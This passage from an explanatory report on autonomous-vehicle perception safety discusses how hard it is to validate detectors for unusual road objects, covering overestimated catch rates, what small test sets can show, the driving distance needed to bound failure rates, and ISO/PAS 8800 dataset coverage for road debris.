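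Even q is easy to overestimate, because it has to cover all the objects that the ordinary detector fails to handle, including those the detector doesn't box. For the network trained on rescaled objects, counting the unboxed objects lowered the estimated share caught on nuScenes OOD from 63% to roughly 8%. The developer would also have to subtract the harm from false alarms, and estimating that harm requires recordings of ordinary driving.

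A small test set limits what even a perfect result can show. If a system handled all 51 of STU's test sequences correctly, and those sequences were a random sample from a larger group, the true failure rate in that group could still be as high as 5.7% at 95% confidence. STU's sequences are not a random sample of what vehicles encounter on the road, so even this limit wouldn't apply to traffic.

Showing that the failure rate per kilometre is low takes far more data. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, a fleet must drive about three million kilometres without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below one per million kilometres. A major software change could make some of that evidence obsolete.

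ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which deals with AI in road vehicles, expects developers to specify what their datasets must cover, based on the safety requirements, and to check for gaps. For road debris, the crash reports offer a starting point. The specification could include tire fragments, furniture and building materials, both lying in the lane and falling from vehicles, at highway speeds. A detector's score on a dataset of these objects would be easier to relate to real crashes than its score on cones, but the developer would still need fleet data to turn that score into a rate.
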